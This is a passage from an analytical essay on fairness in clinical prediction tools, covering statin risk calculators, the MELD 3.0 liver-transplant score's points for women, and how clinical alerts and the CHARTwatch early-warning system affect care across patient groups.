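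These results are good evidence against making equal error rates a goal for statin calculators, but the insurance data were incomplete. For about 82% of patients, the records didn't show whether they had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, mostly because these patients left the insurer, died or started a statin first. The researchers therefore had to give extra weight to the remaining patients. They also assumed that statins prevent the same share of events in everyone and that the records were equally accurate for every group.

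The first study also checked the calibration of the Pooled Cohort Equations, the calculator doctors were using at the time. Neither study tested its own fairness adjustments in actual care. Since then, the change from these equations to PREVENT has let researchers examine a fairness reform in a real guideline.

### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

The 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations consist of four formulas, for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Two people with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol could therefore get different scores because of their race. The equations came from five research cohorts and overestimated risk in more recent patients.

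The American Heart Association's advisers published PREVENT in 2023. It has separate formulas for women and men but not for different races, and it adds kidney function as an input. Its developers used larger and newer datasets, including electronic health records. It also covers people in their thirties and can estimate risk over 30 years.

PREVENT is more accurate overall than the old equations, but its accuracy differs more between races. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reported PREVENT's calibration slopes from the developers' validation data. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher slope means the calculator underestimates risk. PREVENT's slope was 1.26 for Black adults and 1.06 for white adults. The old equations had slopes of 0.56 and 0.52, so they greatly overestimated risk, by about the same amount in both groups.

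Multiplying each cut-off by the slope gives a rough idea of the true risk at which each group qualifies.

| | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Old calculator, score of 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| PREVENT, score of 5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| PREVENT, score of 3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

This simplifies by treating the slope as a fixed ratio at every level of risk. But it suggests that the old guideline in practice recommended statins from a true risk of about 4% in both groups, and that the new one recommends them from a higher true risk, with a larger increase for Black adults. Although PREVENT does not use race, its effective threshold seems to differ more by race than the old calculator's did.

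### Who gains and who loses a recommendation

In the 2024 study, Diao and colleagues used a national health survey to estimate what would happen if doctors switched to PREVENT but kept the 7.5% cut-off. They projected that 14.3 million fewer Americans would be on a statin or have a recommendation for one, 9.9 million men and 4.3 million women. The share would fall by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 points among white adults.

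Only about 40% of the people who should take a preventive statin under the guideline do, so the number actually taking one would fall by 5.8 million. The researchers projected that this would lead to 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, but 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes, a known side effect of statins. Doctors also use the calculator to prescribe blood pressure drugs, and including these raised the projected total to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes.

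The researchers estimated similar rates of extra heart attacks and strokes for Black and white adults, at 62 and 65 per 100,000. But they used PREVENT's own risk estimates to calculate the benefit each person would lose, and PREVENT underestimates risk more for Black adults. Correcting both figures with the calibration slopes gives about 78 per 100,000 Black adults and 69 per 100,000 white adults.

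The 2024 projection assumed that the guideline would adopt the new calculator but keep its old treatment thresholds. In Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?*, Diao warned that a new calculator could alter care for millions if nobody reconsidered the thresholds. The 2026 guideline lowered them, so the 107,000 figure does not describe its effect. More than half of the people who lost a statin recommendation in the projection would still qualify at the new cut-off of 5%, because their median PREVENT risk was 5.3%.

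*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared the two full guidelines using survey data on 24,199 adults. The "start" column below compares the old cut-off of 7.5% with the new one of 5%. The "start or consider" column compares the old cut-off of 5% with the new one of 3%, and also counts younger adults who qualify under the new criteria for high LDL or a high 30-year risk. Each cell shows the change in the number of people taking a statin or recommended one, followed by the change in percentage points.

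| Group | Start | Start or consider |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −3.0 million (−1.6) | +20.8 million (+11.6) |
| Women | +0.6 million (+0.6) | +10.6 million (+11.4) |
| Men | −3.5 million (−4.0) | +10.3 million (+11.7) |
| Black adults | −0.9 million (−4.3) | +1.2 million (+6.2) |
| White adults | −1.7 million (−1.5) | +14.6 million (+12.5) |
| Hispanic adults | −0.3 million (−1.1) | +3.2 million (+12.1) |
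| Asian adults | −0.1 million (−0.9) | +1.1 million (+11.0) |

The new calculator alone would have removed 10.4 million people from the "start" group, but the lower cut-off brought back 7.4 million. The group had a net loss of 5.3 million people aged 40 to 75, partly offset by a gain of 2.1 million aged 76 to 79, whom the old guideline did not assess by risk. This exchange is doubtful because trials show a weaker benefit from statins after age 75. The changes didn't vary meaningfully by insurance status, income or education.

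Black adults had the least favorable change under both definitions. Under the old "start" rule, 47.7% of Black adults were on a statin or had a recommendation for one, compared with 44.6% of white adults. Under the new rule, the shares are almost equal, at 43.5% and 43.1%. On the broader definition, the study's figures imply that the share rose from about 52% to 58% among Black adults and from 50% to 62% among white adults, leaving white adults with the higher share. These shares are not adjusted for age or health. But Black Americans have higher death rates from cardiovascular disease, so equal or lower rates of treatment are not a sign of fairness.

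It is easier to defend the loss of statin recommendations among men. Diao and colleagues suggest that the old calculator overestimated men's risk by more than women's. If so, many of the men who lost a recommendation shouldn't have had one.

Other studies found a similar overall expansion in statin eligibility. The American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026) describes a study that found 21.5 million people newly eligible. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 25 million. Much of the increase comes from the use of 30-year risk. In the second study, 16 million people aged 30 to 59 had a 30-year risk of at least 10% although their 10-year risk was below 3%. The survey doesn't follow people for 30 years,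 so it can't show whether the 30-year estimates are accurate, or equally accurate for each race.

Medical records show the same racial pattern. Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues (2026), in *New 2026 Hyperlipidemia Guideline Expand Treatment Eligibility*, applied both guidelines to more than 21 million patients of health systems that use Epic's record software. They found that 13.9% of patients became eligible for treatment and 0.6% lost eligibility. Black patients made up 11.6% of all patients but 47.5% of those who lost eligibility. These figures imply that about 2.4% of Black patients lost eligibility, compared with 0.4% of white patients. Overall, eligibility rose by 8 percentage points among Black patients and 15 among white patients, and by 16 among women and 10 among men.

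Few patients lose a recommendation partly because Bartelt and colleagues compared the old guideline's main cut-off of 7.5%, or 5% for patients with extra risk factors, with the new guideline's lowest cut-off of 3%. More patients would lose a recommendation at hospitals that send doctors a reminder only at 5%. Diao and colleagues note that health systems haven't settled on one cut-off, and that the choice could create disparities. They did not estimate how the new guideline will affect the number of heart attacks and strokes.

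### The near-threshold argument

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* that removing race from a calculator often does patients little harm, even when it makes the predictions clearly worse. The recommendation changes only for patients whose risk estimates with and without race fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and their true risk is usually close to it. If the cut-off is the point where the benefits and harms of treatment are equal, patients close to it have little to gain or lose from either recommendation.

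For example, suppose the cut-off is 7.5% and a Black patient's true risk is 8.5%, but a calculator without race estimates 7%. The patient misses out on a statin that would have left them about 0.3 percentage points better off. If the true risk is 20% and the estimate is 15%, the error is much larger, but the patient still gets the statin.

The researchers tested this on the Pooled Cohort Equations and on calculators for breast and lung cancer. They treated each original calculator as correct. To remove race, they averaged the scores a person would get as a member of each racial group, giving more weight to the groups most common among people with similar risk factors. The resulting heart calculator underestimated the risk of Black adults. Yet 98% of people got the same statin recommendation whether or not the calculator used race. For breast and lung cancer, recommendations stayed the same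 for 97% and 95% of people.

Including race in the heart-risk calculator increased net benefit by 2.0 units per 10,000 people, compared with 388 units from using the race-free version instead of treating nobody. One unit is the value of treating one person who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke. Since statins prevent about 27.5% of these events, 2.0 units are equivalent to preventing roughly one heart attack or stroke per 20,000 people. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from including race for any of the three diseases.

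*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) makes the same argument about diabetes. The Asian patient in the earlier diabetes example had an estimated risk of 1.15% and a true risk of nearly 2%. That is a serious error for a calculator, but the true risk was only about half a percentage point above the 1.5% screening threshold.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) points out that leaving race out lowers well-being whenever it changes the best decision. Coots and colleagues don't dispute this, but their results suggest that the loss per person is small. Someone who thinks that including race in a calculator encourages doctors to see race as biological might accept that loss. Across 100 million adults, though, half an event per 10,000 people adds up to about 5,000 heart attacks and strokes.

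### When the argument fails

The argument's weakest assumption, at least for statins, is that the cut-off is the break-even point. The Stanford team found that the 7.5% figure came from expert judgement. The guideline committee had compared the heart attacks and strokes that statins prevent with the diabetes cases they cause. If the committee had counted a new case of diabetes as equal to a heart attack, the break-even risk for a moderate dose would have been about 2.5%. A heart attack is worse than diabetes, so the true figure may be even lower.

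The new guideline has a similar gap: it recommends starting a statin at 5% risk but cites evidence of net benefit from 3%. A Black adult who scores just under 5% has a true risk of perhaps 6.3%. If the break-even point is 5%, this patient loses a net benefit of about 0.4 percentage points by going without a statin. If it is 3%, the loss is 0.9 points, or 9 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 such patients. The guideline still recommends considering a statin just below 5%, so the actual loss depends on what the doctor and patient decide.

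A wrong risk estimate is also more likely to change a patient's recommendation when a guideline has several cut-offs. Coots and colleagues used one cut-off for statins and acknowledge that more would increase the number of changed recommendations. The 2026 guideline has three for the ten-year risk and another for the 30-year risk. Coots and colleagues also acknowledge that including race could be more useful if some groups benefit more from treatment. But including race can make a calculator worse if the records are biased. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, a calculator that includes race will underestimate that group's risk.

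The argument fails most clearly when treatment is scarce, because supply then sets the cut-off and patients near it may have a lot to gain. Suppose the break-even risk is still 7.5%, but there are only enough statins for people with an estimated risk above 12%. A patient with a true risk of 13% and an estimated risk of 11% goes untreated and loses 1.5 percentage points of benefit, five times as much as the patient in the first example.

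Coots and colleagues modelled this case, in which about a quarter of people would qualify. Without race, the net benefit for Black patients was 533 per 10,000, and including race added about 80. Some of that gain would come from other patients losing their place to someone at higher risk. This failure matters little for heart calculators because statins are cheap and doctors rarely have to ration them. It matters much more for donor organs, where many patients who would clearly benefit have to wait.

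## Liver transplant priority scores and women

Donor livers are so scarce that a patient ranked slightly too low on the waiting list may die before receiving one. In the United States, that rank depends mainly on the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). For two decades, the score ranked many women below men who were no sicker. In July 2023, the transplant network changed the formula to correct this, partly by giving women extra points.

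### How the score ranks patients

MELD predicts a patient's risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), lists the four blood tests that went into the score before the reform:

- bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears
- INR, which rises when blood clots too slowly
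- creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail
- sodium, which tends to fall in advanced liver disease

Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means greater urgency. When a liver becomes available, OPTN's computer system ranks the candidates by score, blood type, distance from the donor hospital and waiting time. The liver goes to the first candidate whose doctors accept it. There is no fixed threshold for getting an offer, so a difference of one or two points can determine whether a patient gets one this week or has to wait longer.

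Some patients have an "exception" score because their blood tests don't reflect their risk. Many of these patients have liver cancer, which is more common in men. OPTN sets most exception scores relative to the median score at which patients near the donor hospital get transplants. It last revised that median in March 2026, according to its *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026).

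### Why women with the same score were sicker

Women on average have less muscle than men, so a woman's creatinine can look fairly normal when her kidneys are failing. Cafarella cites research showing that women got 1 to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function.

Women on the waiting list were 8.6% more likely to die than men and 14.4% less likely to get a liver from a deceased donor, according to a study described in Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022). The MELD priority score seems to have widened the gap. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that American women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD was introduced and 14% below afterwards. In Germany, the gap grew from 11% to 23%, according to *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*,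 which covered 25,943 patients. Although MELD is an objective formula, it gives too low a score to women whose creatinine understates their kidney disease.

Body size, like creatinine, contributes to women's disadvantage. A large liver may not fit in a small patient's abdomen, so smaller patients can accept fewer of the available livers. Exception scores also help men more often than they help women.

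Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. In the study that Healio describes, adjusting for body size reduced the 14.4% transplant gap to 8.4%, and adjusting for creatinine reduced it to 4.7%, which makes creatinine the bigger factor. The German study found that creatinine lowered women's scores by a median of one point and that height mattered most. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, found that the transplant gap disappeared after they adjusted for height.

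These results are hard to separate because short people tend to have less muscle, so adjusting for height may also remove some of the creatinine effect. The data that OPTN's liver committee reviewed help a little. Women shorter than 167.6 cm had a higher risk of death than men of any height. Short men got fewer transplants than tall men but were no more likely to die. The committee concluded that height mainly affects access to a suitable liver, while sex is more closely linked to the risk of death. Because MELD is supposed to predict death, the committee chose to add sex to the score and leave height out.

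### One patient under both formulas

The new score, MELD 3.0, gives women 1.33 extra points. It also adds albumin, a blood protein whose level falls as the liver fails, and changes the weight of every existing test. It counts creatinine only up to 3.0 mg/dL instead of 4.0, which lowers the maximum points for kidney failure from 13 to 12.

*Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)* sets out the original formula and the new one. For a patient with a normal sodium of 137, the sodium terms are zero. The old score is then

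9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43,

and the new score is

MELD 3.0, the score used to rank adults waiting for a liver transplant in the United States, adds 1.33 points for women. Earlier versions tended to underestimate women's risk of dying on the waiting list, partly because they used creatinine to measure kidney function. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, which gave them lower scores than men with similar kidney function. Before rounding, the MELD 3.0 score is 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6, plus the 1.33 points for women.

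A woman with a bilirubin of 5, an INR of 1.8, an albumin of 3.0 and a creatinine of 1.3 would score 21.6 (rounded to 22) under the old formula and 23.6 (rounded to 24) under the new one. A man with the same liver results and equally poor kidney function might have a creatinine of 1.6 because he has more muscle.

| | Woman, creatinine 1.3 | Man, creatinine 1.6 | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
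| Old score | 22 | 24 | 2.0 |
| MELD 3.0 without the points for women | 22 | 24 | 2.1 |
| MELD 3.0 | 24 | 24 | 0.8 |

The other changes slightly widen the gap between these two patients, because creatinine now has a larger weight below the cap. The 1.33 points remove a little under two-thirds of the gap, and the rest doesn't show once the scores are rounded.

Before MELD 3.0 was adopted, its developers tested it on past patients, grouped into bands by score. Of 221 women who had died, a net 33 (14.9%) moved into a higher band under the new formula, compared with a net 12 (4.1%) of the men who had died. The new formula was therefore better at identifying women at risk of death. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.862 to 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking. An evaluator who looked only at that figure could easily have concluded that the change wasn't worthwhile.

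### Transplants after July 2023

There is strong evidence that women's access to transplants improved, at least for the first year. In *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*, written for OPTN, Plasencia (2025) compared the years before and after the change. Women's transplant rate rose from 78.7 to 112.0 per 100 person-years of waiting, and men's rose from 92.4 to 108.9. The difference between women's and men's rates after the change was not statistically significant. Women's share of transplants rose from 35.5% to 39.7%.

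Kwong, Weaver and colleagues had predicted something close to this in *Meld 3.0 for Liver Allocation*. In their simulation, women's rate rose from 38.8 to 41.2 and men's fell from 42.3 to 40.8. Men's actual rate also rose because more livers became available, which made the reform much less painful than it would have been with a fixed supply.

To separate the effect of the new score from other changes, Tanaka and colleagues compared the change in women's chances of a transplant with the change in men's over the same period, so that anything affecting both sexes equally would cancel out. They used daily records for 60,159 candidates from February 2020 to September 2024. Before the new score took effect, women's odds of a transplant were 14% lower than men's. When it took effect, women's odds improved by 36% relative to men's. The estimated improvement was 18% when the researchers allowed three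 months for the system to settle.

But the advantage then faded. By the end of the study, the model's estimate of women's relative change was 0.81, which would mean that they were further behind men than before the reform. That seems too pessimistic given Plasencia's figures for the first twelve months, and the end of a fitted trend is usually its least reliable part. The fading may still be real. One possible reason is that women who had been just short of an offer in July 2023 got the points, received livers and left the list, while the women who joined later started further from an offer.

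### Deaths on the waiting list

It is less clear whether fewer women die while waiting for a transplant. Besides OPTN's report, two analyses compared women and men before and after the change. The hepatologist Allison Kwong presented one at a 2024 conference, and the American liver-disease association (AASLD) gives the results in a release, *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*. The other is *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026).

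| Source | Measure | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASLD | Died or became too sick within 90 days | 14.4%, 9.1% | 9.9%, 7.7% |
| Plasencia | Deaths and removals for being too sick, per 100 person-years | 19.5, 20.6 | 16.9, 17.2 |
| Di Napoli and colleagues | Alive after 180 days | 92.9%, 92.3% | 93.9%, 92.8% |

In Kwong's figures, the gap shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.4. Part of this could be due to a change in who joined the list, since women's share of new registrations rose from 40.1% to 43.4%. If doctors began to list women earlier in their illness, fewer women would die within 90 days even if the score had no effect.

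Plasencia's death rates seem to show the opposite, but they are calculated by dividing deaths by the total time patients spent waiting. When patients get transplants sooner, that total falls, and the same number of deaths produces a higher rate. The number of women who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 712 to 667. As a share of all women on the list during the year, this was a fall from 8.8% to 7.7%, while the men's share fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. By this measure, the gap narrowed from 1.4 points to 0.8.

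Di Napoli and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the reform failed. The survival gap in their figures fell from 0.95 points to 0.51, but the margins of error are so wide that it might not have changed. They also report that women's risk of death was about 16% higher than men's, but that figure averages both periods, so it doesn't measure the reform's effect. Their analysis follows patients only until they leave the list, so it doesn't count removal for being too sick as a death. They say both groups cover 443 days of new listings, but the dates they give span about 320 and 420 days.

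Together, the studies suggest that the gap in deaths probably narrowed but didn't close. In Kwong's data, women without an exception had a median score of 29 when they got a liver, compared with 26 for men, which means women still have to become sicker than men before they get a transplant.

### A fairer score that uses sex

The old MELD formula gave women with failing kidneys a lower priority than equally sick men, yet it would pass any label-swap test for sex because it didn't include sex. MELD 3.0, which didn't create that disparity, would do badly on the same test because changing "female" to "male" lowers almost every woman's score by a point or two.

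A rule against demographic terms would have left that gap in place. Removing race from kidney equations helped Black patients get transplants, and adding sex to the liver score did the same for women. The test in both cases is whether patients with the same score have the same need. The points for women are also better supported than many demographic adjustments, because the developers estimated them from deaths on the waiting list.

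*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ allocation, suggests that the 1.33 points for women could over-correct. It cites liver cancer patients, whose exception points appear to have been too generous. The comparison is weak because exception points are set by policy, while the points for women come from a model fitted to deaths. Over-correction would also mean that women died less often than men on the waiting list, but all three analyses found that women died more often.

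### Whether one bonus fits all women

A more convincing objection is that 1.33 points is an average. The formula counts any creatinine below 1.0 as 1.0, so a man and a woman with healthy kidneys usually get the same creatinine points, and the woman still gets the bonus. Patients on regular dialysis all get the maximum creatinine value, so muscle mass doesn't affect their scores either. But the bonus is too small for the woman in the worked example. Some commenters on the proposal noted that a muscular woman would gain points while a frail man with little muscle would get none, even though his creatinine is just as misleading.

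OPTN's committee accepted that muscle mass was the real problem but said that hospitals had no objective and widely available way to measure it, so it used sex as the best available substitute. It made an exception for patients aged 12 to 17, giving both sexes the 1.33 points because girls that age were no more likely than boys to die waiting. A boy who joins the list at 17 keeps the points after he turns 18, although men who join as adults never get them.

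Transgender patients are another difficult case. Transplant centres record a "sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation", which can differ from birth sex, for example if the patient takes hormones. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, found that the two differed for 96 of 28,479 new adult candidates, and saw no sign that centres were using the field to gain an advantage. Of the 45 trans men, 49% got a transplant, compared with 69% of the 51 trans women. The researchers suggest that trans men may be at a disadvantage. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference could be due to chance and the trans men also had much lower scores when they joined the list (a median of 16 against 21).

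The bonus does even less to correct for body size. Plasencia's figures show that candidates with the smallest body surface area had 61% of the transplant rate of the largest candidates both before and after the reform, although everyone's rate rose. In comments published with OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022), Sarah Bernards, Sridhar Tayur and Neil Mehta proposed awarding points by height instead, which would also help short men. Di Napoli and colleagues cite evidence that one or two points for the shortest 8% of women would be enough to reduce their deaths.

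However, MELD would no longer be purely a prediction of death if it included points for height. A short man would move ahead of a tall man who was more likely to die, and would also move up the list for livers that are too big for him. Offering small livers to small patients first would be a more direct solution. The committee said it intended to improve size matching in a later reform.

### Whether a better kidney test would make the bonus unnecessary

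Several commenters asked OPTN to replace creatinine with an estimate of kidney function, and Di Napoli and colleagues suggest the same. The committee declined partly because the common equations still used race at the time. That reason no longer applies, but the equations also include sex. Using one of them in MELD might well be more accurate, but the score would still adjust for sex. The adjustment would be less visible, and it would vary with the patient's creatinine instead of adding the same 1.33 points for every woman.

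*GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* compares MELD 3.0 with GEMA-Na, an alternative score that its developers designed for gender equity. GEMA-Na uses an estimate of kidney function in place of creatinine.

Cystatin C, which depends much less on muscle, could come closer to removing the need for a sex term, but the committee ruled it out because too few liver patients had access to the test. If access improves, developers could refit the score with cystatin C and see how much of the 1.33 points remains. Any remaining points would reflect some other reason that women die more often than men with the same test results, and removing them would bring back part of the old gap.

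## Which patients trigger alerts, and which alerts clinicians act on

The liver score ranks patients automatically, but many decision-support tools affect care only if a clinician responds. An electronic alert is a message in the patient's record or on a clinician's phone that suggests an action, such as giving a vaccine or reassessing a patient who may be getting worse. A patient can miss the suggested care because the alert never appeared (a difference in exposure) or because the clinician ignored it (a difference in response).

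Two studies examined tools in everyday use. The New York study recorded which alerts appeared and whether clinicians acted on them. The Toronto study recorded the care patients received and whether they died, but not how clinicians used the alerts.

### Alerts in New York primary care

*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers 82 sites of an academic health system over two years, one before the Covid pandemic and one after its acute phase. In those years, 512 clinicians, mostly doctors, saw 2,849,606 alerts about 258,254 patients and acted on 14.65% of the alerts.

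Clinicians were counted as acting on an alert if they used it to do something, such as place an order, open a set of suggested orders or record a diagnosis. This is only a rough guide to the care patients got, because it included doctors who opened the suggested orders and closed them again, but not those who dismissed a vaccine reminder and then ordered the vaccine from the usual menu.

After the researchers adjusted for the type of visit, the patient's health and the broad category of alert, clinicians were 1.75% less likely to act on an alert for a Black patient than for a white one, a difference of about 3 in every 1,000 alerts. They were more likely to act on alerts for Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients. When the researchers compared responses to the same specific alert, no difference by race was statistically significant.

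The paper describes this second model as adjusting for both the alert and the clinician, but it accounted for the clinician only by grouping each clinician's alerts when calculating margins of error. This allows for similarity among one doctor's decisions, which widens the margins, but it doesn't remove differences between doctors. A gap can therefore stop being significant without shrinking. Viswanadham and colleagues report that the gaps did shrink, so smaller gaps and wider margins probably both contributed. The original gap for Black patients was tiny in any case.

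The circumstances of the visit mattered far more. Clinicians were 28% less likely to act on an alert at a follow-up visit and 32% less likely at a visit for an acute illness. The chance of a response fell by about 3% with each hour of the working day, so clinicians were roughly a fifth less likely to respond to an alert at 5 p.m. than to one at 9 a.m.

These effects could still produce unequal care. If one group has more late-day appointments, clinicians will ignore more of its alerts, and a model that holds the hour constant will not show this as a difference between groups. Visit type did vary by race, with preventive visits making up a third of Asian patients' visits compared with a quarter of visits overall.

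The study couldn't compare patients by insurance, because 62.5% of that information was missing.

### What the exposure ratios mean

Patient groups differed much more in their exposure to alerts than in how clinicians responded to them. Relative to preventive-care alerts, medication alerts had a relative risk ratio of 0.45 for Black patients compared with white patients, and vaccination alerts had a ratio of 0.70 for Hispanic patients. The first figure means that the ratio of medication alerts to preventive-care alerts was 55% lower for Black patients than for white patients. It doesn't mean that Black patients got 55% fewer medication alerts.

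The researchers took the alerts that fired and modelled which category each one belonged to, with preventive care as the baseline. Leaving aside the adjustments for age, health and type of visit, the ratio is

(medication alerts / preventive alerts, for Black patients) ÷ (medication alerts / preventive alerts, for white patients).

The table shows two invented ways to get 0.45, each using the same number of patients in both groups.

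| | Preventive alerts | Medication alerts | Medication alerts per 100 preventive alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Black patients, if they get fewer medication alerts | 200 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Black patients, if they get more preventive alerts | 444 | 20 | 4.5 |

In the last row, Black patients get exactly as many medication alerts as white patients.

Medication alerts do seem to have made up an unusually small share of the alerts for Black patients, and the study's other ratios suggest that extra preventive alerts don't fully explain this. Extra preventive alerts would have lowered the ratios for every other category too, but Black patients had ratios of 1.31 for chronic-disease alerts and 1.14 for screening alerts. Measured against chronic-disease alerts, medication alerts were even rarer, with a ratio of 0.34 (0.45 divided by 1.31) instead of 0.45.

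But this doesn't show that the system withheld alerts that Black patients needed. An alert fires when a patient's record meets a rule, so if a medication alert warns about a risky drug, a group that takes the drug less often should get fewer warnings. If a vaccination alert fires when a vaccine is overdue, a lower ratio for Hispanic patients could mean either that more of them were up to date or that the rule missed them because their records were incomplete.

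Testing whether the alerts are biased would require identifying the patients who should have triggered each alert and checking how many did. Viswanadham and colleagues analysed only the alerts that fired. They also left out visits without any alerts, so a patient whom every rule missed would not be in the data. The paper's suggestion that bias may be built into the alerts is plausible, but these ratios are weak evidence for it.

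With race and health held constant, alerts about social needs had a ratio of 0.30, relative to preventive alerts, for patients from the most socially vulnerable areas compared with those from the least vulnerable. This result is more worrying than the others because patients from the most vulnerable areas probably have more social needs, which makes an innocent explanation harder to find. However, the ratio has the same limitations as the others, and social-needs alerts were only 1.9% of the total.

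Some of the most extreme ratios come from very small groups. For example, the 212 patients whose race was recorded as "Other" had a ratio of 9.80 for social-needs alerts.

### Alerts for women

Women had higher ratios than men in every category measured against preventive care.

| Category of alert | Ratio for women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Screening | 12.10 |
| Social needs | 2.94 |
| Medication | 1.98 |
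| Chronic disease | 1.30 |
| Vaccination | 1.27 |

The screening figure is probably mostly appropriate, since breast and cervical screening are largely for women. Because all five ratios are above 1, preventive alerts must have made up a smaller share of women's alerts than of comparable men's. The paper's discussion says women were less likely to receive vaccination and medication alerts, but its results show the opposite.

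Clinicians were also about 6% less likely to act on alerts for women than for men, given the same type of visit and category of alert. If they acted on 15% of men's alerts, for example, they would act on about 14% of women's. This gap is larger than the one for Black patients, but the alert categories are broad, so women may have received different, less useful alerts within each category.

Viswanadham and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each gap in response was due to the type of alert. For the effect of race through social-needs alerts, the analysis produced an odds ratio of about 10²⁸, which can't be a real effect. Even if clinicians had ignored every social-needs alert, excluding those alerts would raise the overall response rate only from 14.65% to 14.94%.

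The cause is probably the 312 Pacific Islander patients, who got almost no social-needs alerts. The model represents their low alert rate as a large negative number, and the method multiplies this by another large negative number, which represents how rarely clinicians act on these alerts. The product is 65 on a logarithmic scale, and converting it to an odds ratio gives the absurd figure.

The researchers urge caution about this estimate but take a similar one for women more seriously. The second estimate implies that the mix of alerts women received cut the odds of a response by more than two-thirds. It also comes from multiplying coefficients from the same model, so it should carry no weight either.

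### An early-warning system in Toronto

*From compute to care* describes CHARTwatch, a machine-learning system that predicts which patients on the general medicine wards of a Toronto hospital will die there or need intensive care. Every hour, it assigns each patient to a risk group based on demographic details, blood tests and vital signs. It sends high-risk alerts to phones carried by the medical teams and the charge nurse. Doctors can also see the risk groups in the software they use to organise their teams, and charge nurses get a list by email twice a day. The hospital's standard response to a high-risk alert includes reassessing the patient promptly, but staff still decide on the treatment.

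Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) evaluated the system in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*. Such evaluations are rare. Only 16 of the 121 studies covered by the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* considered equity, including this one.

Colacci and colleagues compared patients treated before the launch with patients treated between late 2020 and mid-2022. They worked out which of the earlier patients CHARTwatch would have flagged, to compare similar patients in the two periods. They then divided patients by age, sex, homelessness, the material resources of their neighbourhood, and its share of racialised residents and newcomers to Canada.

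The system's sensitivity was broadly similar in all groups, meaning it caught about the same share of patients who went on to die or need intensive care. Its specificity was lower among the oldest patients, so it gave more false alarms for them. Specificity didn't differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood.

The difference by age isn't necessarily a fault. Older patients are generally at higher risk, and error rates usually differ between groups with different levels of risk, as in the diabetes example. A false alarm here mostly leads to an extra check, which does little harm unless the patient is also given drugs they don't need.

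Similar sensitivity across groups may also mean little if few patients in some groups became seriously ill. *P-WIN deployment* describes a warning system in a children's intensive care unit that caught 83% of serious deteriorations in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the paper concludes that the model "exhibited fairness". With a gap that large, a hospital would be unwise to treat the result as reassuring.

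CHARTwatch's evaluators also had no reliable data on individual patients' race. Using neighbourhood data instead tends to hide differences between groups. If a system caught 80% of deteriorations in white patients and 60% in racialised patients, it would catch 76% in an area where 20% of patients are racialised and 66% in an area where 70% are. Comparing the two areas would show a gap of 10 percentage points, when the real gap between the groups is 20.

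### Care and deaths after CHARTwatch

The changes in care partly matched the predictions. The system was about equally sensitive in every group, and staff recorded vital signs more often in every group after the launch. They also prescribed more antibiotics and ordered fewer MRI scans. Their use of X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound and intravenous fluids did not change consistently.

The clearest mismatch between accuracy and changes in care involved homeless patients. CHARTwatch's accuracy was similar for patients with and without homes. But the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether staff should try to resuscitate them, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change for other patients. An audit of the predictions alone would have missed this difference.

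We can't tell from the number of orders whether the change was good. Staff may have neglected to ask homeless patients what they wanted, and the standard response may have prompted them to start asking. That would be an improvement, and it fits the lower rate of these orders among homeless patients before the launch. But a code status order can request full treatment or rule it out. If most of the new orders ruled out resuscitation, we would want to know whether the patients had freely agreed.

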